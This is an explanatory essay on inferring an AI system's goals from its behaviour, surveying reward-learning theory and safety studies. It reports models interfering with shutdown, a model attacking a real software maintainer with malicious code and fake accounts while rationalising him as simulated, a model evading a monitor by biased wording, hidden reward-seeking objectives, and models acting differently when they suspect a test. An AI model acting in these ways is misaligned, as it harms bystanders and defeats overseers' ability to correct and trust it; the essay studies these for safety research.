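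The third program is harder to exclude. With the order of all its rewards reversed and β negative, it makes exactly the same choices between A, B and C as a program that wants A most. Researchers normally assume that β is positive, which seems reasonable because an agent that regularly gets the opposite of what it wants would be very odd. It would be less odd if someone had swapped the labels on two buttons and the program never saw which option it received. The program would press the button marked B, get A, and look to us like a program that wanted A.

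The rule also leaves open why the program picks B one time in ten. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume the agent always does what is best for it but can see something the observer can't, so B may really be the better option on those occasions. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often assume that the agent prefers to vary its actions. Both assumptions lead to the same formula, so counting the program's choices can't show whether it prefers variety or is responding to something hidden.

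The one choice in ten is useful to the observer, because a program that picked A every time would show only that it preferred A, not the size of *d*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that comparisons with mistakes of exactly this form can determine a reward function more closely than comparisons without any mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited data and a known β, and the paper notes that real people rarely follow the rule exactly.

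### Any goal with any behaviour

The program with the negative β is one case of a much wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner covers how well or badly the agent pursues what it wants, including the effects of its biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer may know π completely, including what the agent would do in every possible situation, but she has to work out both *p* and *R* from it.

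Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function we give it. For example, a chess champion might be trying to lose but have a planner that goes wrong in exactly the way needed to win.

Nobody would believe this about a chess champion, partly because simpler explanations are available. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simpler explanations would lead us to the right one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out.

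Several absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour are very short. In one, the agent wants nothing and has a planner that simply produces its policy. In another, it wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a third, it wants to avoid doing whatever it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else, so hardly any explanation could be shorter.

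A realistic account of a person needs more than a record of their actions. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. To call this a bias, we have to decide what they would have paid otherwise, which we can't work out from what they did pay. We also have to decide this separately for each product, since the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

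Preferring simpler accounts also fails to separate a realistic account from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and add a step to the planner that reverses them back, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few symbols.

Some of these arguments are more secure than others. All of them require a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that a realistic account is long, but they do not prove it. The argument about reversal does not depend on that claim. It requires only a language in which minus signs add little length, and it is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to tell whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

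Bertrand Russell thought that simplicity favoured defining desire by behaviour. But a short explanation that fits the behaviour perfectly can leave out desires altogether, as the agent that wants nothing illustrates. If we think the champion wants to win, we must be relying on more than how short an explanation is and how well it fits.

Mistakes of this kind could be serious for a machine that is supposed to help people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such a machine when it makes no assumptions about how rational people are. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall will be at least half the greatest possible for some possible set of human wants.

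People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. Interpretationists such as Lewis had said something similar about the principle of charity. The assumptions work well for Nora, since hardly anyone wants to be run over. We know much less about what to assume for a program that learned an unfamiliar task by trial and error.

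### What remains when we know how the agent chooses

Suppose the agent follows the rule for P(A) with a known positive β, which is the most helpful assumption available. This fixes *d* for one isolated choice, but some uncertainty remains when one action leads to another.

Suppose a robot carries a letter from the hall through the kitchen to the study, and a reward counts for nine-tenths as much if it comes one step later. On one account, the robot is rewarded only for delivering the letter. On another, it also gets 9 for entering the kitchen, −1 for each step it stays there and −10 for leaving. These extra rewards always cancel out. If the robot goes in and straight out again, the −10 comes a step after the 9, so it counts as −9. If it stays in the kitchen for ever, the −1 penalties also add up to −9 once discounted. So the robot behaves the same on both accounts, although reaching the kitchen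 is worth something in itself on only one of them.

We can construct such extras by giving every situation any number we like, called its potential. On each step, we add the potential of the new situation, reduced by the discount for delay, and subtract the potential of the old one. In the example, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that rewards for actions remain uncertain to this extent "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for things that never happen.

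Further observations can help. If the robot began to value the next step's reward at only half, the extras for a visit to the kitchen would come to 9 − 5 = 4. It would have a reason to go there even without a letter, and we could see whether it went. We could also assume that the robot cares only about which room it is in. This excludes the second account, because its rewards depend on whether the robot stays in the kitchen or leaves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the exact condition under which this assumption determines the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. The condition depends on how actions lead from one situation to another.

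A different uncertainty arises when actions have random results. Suppose a robot keeps pressing a button on a machine that gives it tea or coffee with equal probability, and we work out that a press is worth 5 to it on average. Tea may be worth 10 and coffee nothing, or the other way round. The difference doesn't matter until someone alters the machine to give only coffee. Then we need to know which is true, but the behaviour we have seen fits both. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on the results of actions, a reward function learned in one environment may be completely wrong in another for actions whose results have changed. They suggest combining behaviour from several environments. In this case, we could offer the robot a choice between tea and coffee.

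Many purposes do not require finding the one true reward function. Google could use any function that ranked routes in the right order. The remaining uncertainty matters more for predicting what a system would do if its surroundings changed.

An AI system's goals are easier to work out when researchers start with a short list of possibilities. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally quick, and she always takes the one that starts north through a park. One morning she sets off east. A method based only on shortest routes cannot tell where she is going, but *GRAIL* learns from her earlier walks and infers that she is going to work. In simulated tasks with habits of this kind, it recognised goals almost perfectly, while an earlier method scored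 between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. It could do this because the researchers had supplied a complete list of goals and examples of the agent pursuing each one.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did something similar for beliefs and desires together. They simulated pedestrians who chose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believed were closed. If a pedestrian stops visiting a favourite place, she may have lost interest in it or may think it has shut. Doering and colleagues trained a program to tell these cases apart by giving it the simulated pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, information that nobody has about an AI system whose goals are in doubt. They acknowledge that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and preferences, and do not claim that behaviour alone would identify them.

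### The same record and a new patient

Perhaps we could predict what an AI system will do without settling every question about its goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) investigate how far past behaviour allows this, starting from generous assumptions. They assume that the system acts as if it had a model of how the world works, and does whatever that model implies is best. They also assume that the system is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where we have watched it, and that we can observe the quantity it is trying to maximise. Under these assumptions, we know the system's goal and lack only its beliefs about what would happen in other settings.

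Their main example is a medical system with two treatments, which we can call the pill and the injection. Two-fifths of the patients have a certain level of blood pressure. The pill works for all of them, and the injection for half. Doctors now want to use the system for people who take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

From the 40 per cent of patients who already had this blood pressure, we know that in the new setting the pill will work for at least 40 per cent of people and the injection for at least 20 per cent. We have never seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at this blood pressure, and either treatment could work for all of them or none. The success rate is therefore between 40 and 100 per cent for the pill, and between 20 and 80 per cent for the injection. The system may believe that the pill is better by up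 to 80 percentage points or that the injection is better by up to 40. Its past behaviour is consistent with both beliefs, so we cannot rule out either choice.

If nine-tenths of the original patients had already had this blood pressure, we could have predicted that a system that met the assumptions would not choose the injection, because the pill would work for at least 90 per cent and the injection for at most 55 per cent. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test. We can rule out a decision if, given what we have seen, its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another decision. Watching the system in several settings narrows the range of possible results. But if the system learns only that something about its patients has changed, and we do not know what it takes the change to be, we cannot rule out any decision.

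The limits are wider under more realistic assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, it may prefer the injection by up to 55 points or the pill by up to 88. The system may also have learned to pursue a stand-in for the patient's health. If the stand-in agrees with actual health in at least 90 per cent of the cases where a patient is healthy, the limits are 64 points for the injection and 82 for the pill. If we know nothing about how the stand-in is related to health, we can't learn anything from the record of behaviour about which treatment the system will prefer.

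Some of a system's beliefs may make no difference to what we observe. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes its decision about a patient is fair, in the sense that the result would have been the same if the patient had belonged to a different group. They prove that every possible record of behaviour is compatible with the system believing this, so we can never conclude from behaviour alone that it believes its decision is unfair in this sense.

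These results are more useful than a general warning that behaviour may mislead us, because we can use them to judge when a prediction is safe and what further evidence would help. But they concern a system whose goal we can already observe, or at least relate to something observable, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is how to do either.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, have the more modest aim of measuring how far an agent behaves as though it were pursuing a goal we have in mind. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and quantify how much attributing that goal to the agent helps us predict its behaviour.

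For a single decision with *n* options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(*choice* | *situation*, β) − ln(1/*n*)].

P is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal with reliability β would have made the choice we saw. The last term is the result of guessing at random. We try every value of β and keep the one that predicts best, so a clumsy agent can still get credit for pursuing the goal. For several decisions in a row, we add up the results.

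In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or to its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If the goal gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best value of β is ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

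A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Similarly, the program that picks A nine times in ten scores about 0.37 for both the goal of getting A and the goal of getting B. Doubling all the rewards makes no difference either, since the best β is then half as large. MEG therefore does not depend on how we divide β*d* between β and *d*, so we cannot use it to find the correct division. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could give a negative score to an agent that does worse than chance. We would then be assuming that agents usually get what they want.

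An agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, such as the bride's wish that it had not rained. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as an advantage of the measure. A zero is certainly better than a score that would let us say that a stone wants the moon to stay in orbit.

The researchers also tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's movements more random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept its behaviour optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the agent's actual goal fell, because reaching the goal was now weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted its movements, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares,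 so it looked as if it wanted only those. An observer who relied on the highest score would have attributed to it a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. A different model may give a different score, and nothing in the system makes one model the correct choice.

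Some of their examples are less damaging than they look. In one, the mouse is in a grid without any cheese. All routes are then equally good, so they say that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition of goal-directedness is too permissive. But the mouse scores zero under the formula, as they acknowledge in a note, and that is reasonable if zero means that we have no evidence. The mouse may still be searching for cheese, just as Nora was searching for tea that her flatmate had thrown away, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

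Their point about how precisely we describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or something to stop it being hungry, or it may have learned to look for something yellow. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. Before we can calculate MEG, we have to decide which such differences to include, and the decision affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues give an extreme example. If we allow any goal about an agent's own actions, every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because we can say it wants to do exactly what it does. This is one of the short, absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

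Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the method will work outside simple examples. It usually treats everything except one agent as part of the surroundings. If two mice want the same cheese, each may have to consider what the other will do, and one may move away from the cheese as a bluff. We would then have to model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This seriously limits the method in practice, because many AI systems deal with people and with one another, but it does not show that there is no fact about what the mice are doing.

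The best reply to the main argument is that MEG can measure the fit of a model without being subjective. Once we choose which goal and which features of the world to consider, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, and anyone who calculates it correctly will get 0.19. Dennett said much the same about the intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues also describe MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so they need not claim that it completely measures something inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are willing to accept such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

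A goal that fits the behaviour well also implies predictions that could turn out wrong. If we think the mouse is after cheese, we can put yellow wax on one side of the grid and white cheese on the other. If it runs to the wax, "it wants cheese" was a poor description, however high the earlier score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this might separate an agent's real goals from those that merely happened to predict its past behaviour. We could also try different cheeses, or feed the mouse first to see whether it was only hungry. But each test can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behaviour in it, and someone has to think of the test first.

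## What have experiments shown about judging AI goals from outside?

The best-known test of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past pits and enemies to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it became very good at getting there. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran straight past it to the end of the level, still dodging the hazards.

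A program trying to get the coin would have made the same moves during training as one trying to reach the end of the level, so we could not have told them apart even from a perfect score. Moving the coin made it possible to distinguish them. The program's continued skill also mattered, because if it had started falling into pits, we might have thought that it still wanted the coin and was struggling with an unfamiliar level. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something its designers did not intend.

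The test left more than one explanation open, because a program whose goal is to reach the end of the level and one whose goal is to keep moving right will both run past the coin. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in as few as two per cent of the training levels, but to do this they had to know which goals the program might confuse.

In another experiment, they rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, so colour counted for more than shape. It would be odd to call this a mistake, because nothing in its training had favoured either. A third program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. When there were more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not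 use. It seemed to have started pursuing a means for its own sake, like Russell's Demosthenes, who came to desire the hard training that oratory required.

### Carrying on after a shutdown notice

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text and then from further training on many kinds of task, which makes the goals they might have confused much harder to list. In 2025, researchers who had all seen the same piece of behaviour disagreed about what it showed.

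Palisade Research, a nonprofit group, gave several models simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on working. This looked like self-preservation, but the models had also been asked to finish the problems and may have taken that to be the more important instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They reran the experiment with clearer instructions that told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The models they tested then stopped interfering.

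This is good evidence against self-preservation strong enough to outweigh following instructions, because a model with that priority should have interfered whatever the wording. It is weaker evidence against a milder preference for staying on, which a clear order might outweigh, just as Nora's wish not to be a nuisance outweighed her wish for tea. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to, so misunderstanding probably does not explain every case. But a model determined to finish its problems would also resist being shut down halfway through. To separate that goal from self-preservation, we could schedule the shutdown for after the last problem or arrange for another program to finish the work.

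### A real person or part of the exercise?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to interpret much more serious behaviour in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks in an artificial network, and had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In one run, the instructions for Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. After trying the permitted methods without success, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected with the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that nobody was harmed. This was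 the worst case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have wanted only to complete the exercise, and attacked the maintainer because it mistook him or her for a simulated character. Or it may have been willing to attack a real person to complete the exercise. As with Nora and her umbrella, we can't tell what the model wanted until we know what it believed.

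Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to change the belief to see whether the behaviour changed too. In a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

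After about four pieces of new information, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. If it had attacked only because it was mistaken about the maintainer, correcting the mistake should have prevented at least some of the attacks.

The explanation could still be right if Mythos 5 never accepted the correction while it was working. There is some evidence for this, because in the reasoning it wrote out before acting, Mythos 5 sometimes still treated the maintainer as simulated. But its grounds were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer who used such assistants would have had the same file.

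Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model gave them when asked about the maintainer. Mythos 5 gave the most. Less capable models from the same company gave fewer, so a lack of ability does not explain the result. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is to complete the task, though they lack the information about training needed to confirm it. The pattern resembles Russell's example of people who believe that punishment will reform the wicked, and can therefore go on hurting them with a clear conscience. In such cases the desire may have produced the belief, so it is misleading to hold the belief fixed while we work out the desire.

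Mythos 5's behaviour did change when the researchers kept the 16 pieces of information and added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack. It then continued in only 3 of 25 samples, though the researchers still found this worrying. A model that wanted to harm the maintainer, or to finish the exercise no matter what, should have ignored the instruction as readily as it ignored the facts. The results fit better with a model that pursues its task very hard and usually obeys explicit limits, but gives little weight to bystanders' interests unless told to.

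Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

### When the warning comes

Anthropic ran its own replays of the incident, and the results seem at first to conflict with AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention a possible danger to real people, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent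 when Anthropic edited the record to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

This may explain much of the difference, because AISI added its information when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the malicious code. But AISI also gave the model only facts from which it could have concluded that the attack was harmful, while Anthropic's early edit put concern about harm into the model's own reasoning. A model might behave much better when it is already considering the harm than when it just has the information to do so. In AISI's replays, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

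An observer who saw only the early replays would conclude that Mythos 5 was quite responsive to the risk of harming people, but from the late replays alone they would think it indifferent. Economists who estimate preferences from choices usually assume that the preferences stay the same across those choices. A single reward function would have to account for why the same consideration mattered so much less an hour into the task, unless we attribute the change to a lapse in how the model pursued its goals. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect, we cannot tell from the replays alone which description to choose.

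The replays also have practical limits. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses. When Anthropic compared different models, it gave each one a record of Mythos 5's work. A model that continues another model's half-finished attack may not behave as it would have if it had started the task itself.

### Holding back for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack an outsider to get the result it had been asked for. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The rate was 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and no more than 8 per cent for any of the others. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted it.

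These two perfect records may have very different explanations. In their written reasoning for holding back, Opus 5.5 mostly cited the harm an attack would do or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those obstacles are why GPT-5.5 stopped, it might attack when they are smaller. The researchers treat these reasons as only indicative, since many runs contained a mixture and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what made it act. But the models' behaviour also differed at the earlier stages, where Opus 5.5 was the only model that never developed and tested an attack on an outsider.

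A model may also hold back because it has noticed that it is being tested. The possibility of a test of its conduct came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. It came up far more often with more recent Anthropic models, which attacked much less, so it is unclear whether the newer models care more about outsiders or are better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed to the difference, whereas AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

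Suspicion can also distort the results in the other direction. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated. They were, and it might have attacked less if it had believed real people were involved. AISI nevertheless advises testers to count such attacks as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated while attacking real people.

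This difficulty did not arise in CoinRun, because the program could not recognise that the researchers had moved the coin to test it. If a model can recognise tests, "it wants to look harmless when someone is checking" is always an alternative explanation to "it wants to avoid harming people". A more realistic scenario can help to distinguish between the two explanations, but only if the model believes the scenario is real.

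### Auditors with and without inside access

Researchers who build a model can also examine its internal states, which Job's friends and Nora's neighbour could not do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving a model a goal and asking other researchers to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of these quirks. It also exploited some quirks it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general rather than just a set of separate habits.

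Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three could study its internal activity and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. Someone reading only the replies might notice chocolate in an unlikely recipe and dismiss it as a quirk. To identify the goal, the team would have had to connect this with many other oddities and realise that reward models were believed to score them all highly.

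This result is striking, but it rests on only one team without access to the training data and the model's internal states. The successful teams had both, so the comparison shows that having them together helps, but not how much either would have helped alone. The training data also included documents that more or less described the model's goal. A goal that arises by accident can't be expected to come with such documents.

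A successor, *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which tests it from outside. Some tools that worked well alone gave the investigator little help. So access to a model's internals is not always more useful than better prompts. The task was also a little different, because an investigator can discover that a model flatters its users without learning what goal, if any, the flattery serves.

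### A map inside the model

Researchers had planted the hidden objective. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI that nobody had specially altered, and used its internal states to investigate the beliefs behind its mistakes. They showed it a whole grid as text and asked it to move one square at a time to a marked goal.

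The first tests looked only at the model's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance. This is evidence against the kind of confusion found in CoinRun, since a model that always headed for the right-hand side would have done badly when the goal was on the left. But the model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, and we cannot tell from a wrong turn whether it was less strongly directed at the goal or had lost track of where things were.

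When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. But the model would behave the same way if it mistakenly expected to need the key later, so we cannot be sure that it had a second goal.

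To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to aim for the goal.

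This is the kind of evidence that Nora's neighbour needed, since it offers a way to learn about a belief without first assuming a desire. Some of the agreement would have arisen by chance, however, because the model has only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Errors in the recovered map may also come from the probe rather than the model. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the recovered map and about 87 per cent were right on the real grid, so the real grid was a better predictor of its moves. The researchers point out that they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the recovered maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, but a move is also more likely to count as right when there are more candidates.

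A probe can also recover information that a model contains but does not use. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent the goal or the model as being somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at certain points in the text. Changing one layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. They acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the map and the model's moves.

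Probes were better at predicting the next move than the whole route. After the model had finished reasoning, a second kind of probe identified its first move 66 per cent of the time. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly in about 7 per cent of cases. That is far better than the 0.1 per cent expected from random guesses, but it tells us little about a long-term plan.

### Checking a reading of the inside

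Arghal and colleagues could compare the recovered map with the real grid, but researchers who want to read a model's intentions usually have nothing to compare them with. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this matters for tools meant to detect when a model is trying to deceive someone. To test such a tool, we need examples we know are deceptive and others we know are honest. But to label them, we have to know what the model believed and was trying to achieve, and we wanted the tool because we did not know this.

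They illustrate the difficulty with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. In a similar case from machine learning, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have planned to hide something, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly, so we do not know whether a good detector should flag it.

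Other examples are doubtful for different reasons. Many experimenters get a model to deceive by placing it in a story, so it may just be playing a part. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be answering honestly.

One way around the problem is to train a model to have a known goal, as Marks and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but think similar doubts arise, because we still have to establish that training produced the intended goal rather than a collection of reflexes. The model used quirks it had only read about, which is some behavioural evidence of a goal. Another way is to take the labels from a model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. AISI relied heavily on such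 reasoning and acknowledged having no clear way to verify it.

The difficulty is serious but not circular. Smith and colleagues recommend varying what a model is likely to believe across closely related situations and seeing how its actions change. For the dog, we could see whether it tries something else when its owner is plainly sceptical. Enough such experiments could give us examples we were fairly confident about, which we could use to check a tool that reads internal states. But our confidence in the tool would then depend partly on outside tests like moving the coin.

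Anthropic already uses readings of its models' internal activity to investigate whether they behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to these readings examined records of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of being tested to a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. This method goes beyond counting how often a model mentions a test, but cheema complains that the company says little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the model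 would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

A tool for reading internal states can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because people can investigate what it flags. To rule out a hidden goal, we would also need to know how often the tool misses one, and we can measure that only on models whose hidden goals we already know.

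## Can an AI system have wishes that its actions never show?

An assistant that only answers tax questions may be disposed to favour the company that made it, and its users would never find out. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a bias of this sort by giving language models a chance to show it. They asked the models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI.

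On Russell's definition, the tax assistant does not want to favour its maker, because no behaviour-cycle has begun. A dispositional theory can say that it already wants to. Interpretationists may disagree. Dennett would ask whether attributing the goal helps us predict what the assistant does, and it doesn't help with tax questions. For Lewis, the facts to be interpreted included what would happen in circumstances that never arise, so he could attribute the goal to the assistant.

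A model might say it would rather discuss philosophy than list capital cities, but list capital cities when it has the choice. If preference is a pattern of choice, the model prefers listing capitals. An action-based dispositional theory implies the same, provided the model understood that it had a choice. Schwitzgebel's broader theory counts reactions as well as actions, so the model might partly have the preference for philosophy. An interpretationist would look for an explanation that fits both the remark and the choice, which might be that the model wanted to discuss philosophy but thought the user needed the list.

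A model might contain a state that affects neither its words nor its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. If no prompt could ever make such a state show in the model's behaviour, it is not a desire on behavioural or dispositional theories. Dennett would also deny that it is a desire, because it doesn't help predict anything. On Lewis's later view, it might still count as one if the same state drives choices in another version of the model. We might then identify the idle state by what it does in that version, though we would need some reason to think the two states were the same.

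### Preferences about parrots and presidents

Most research concerns preferences that models state. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible by the rule

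P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*)/√(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)).

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the gap between two outcomes' average values into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the combined spread, it picks the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

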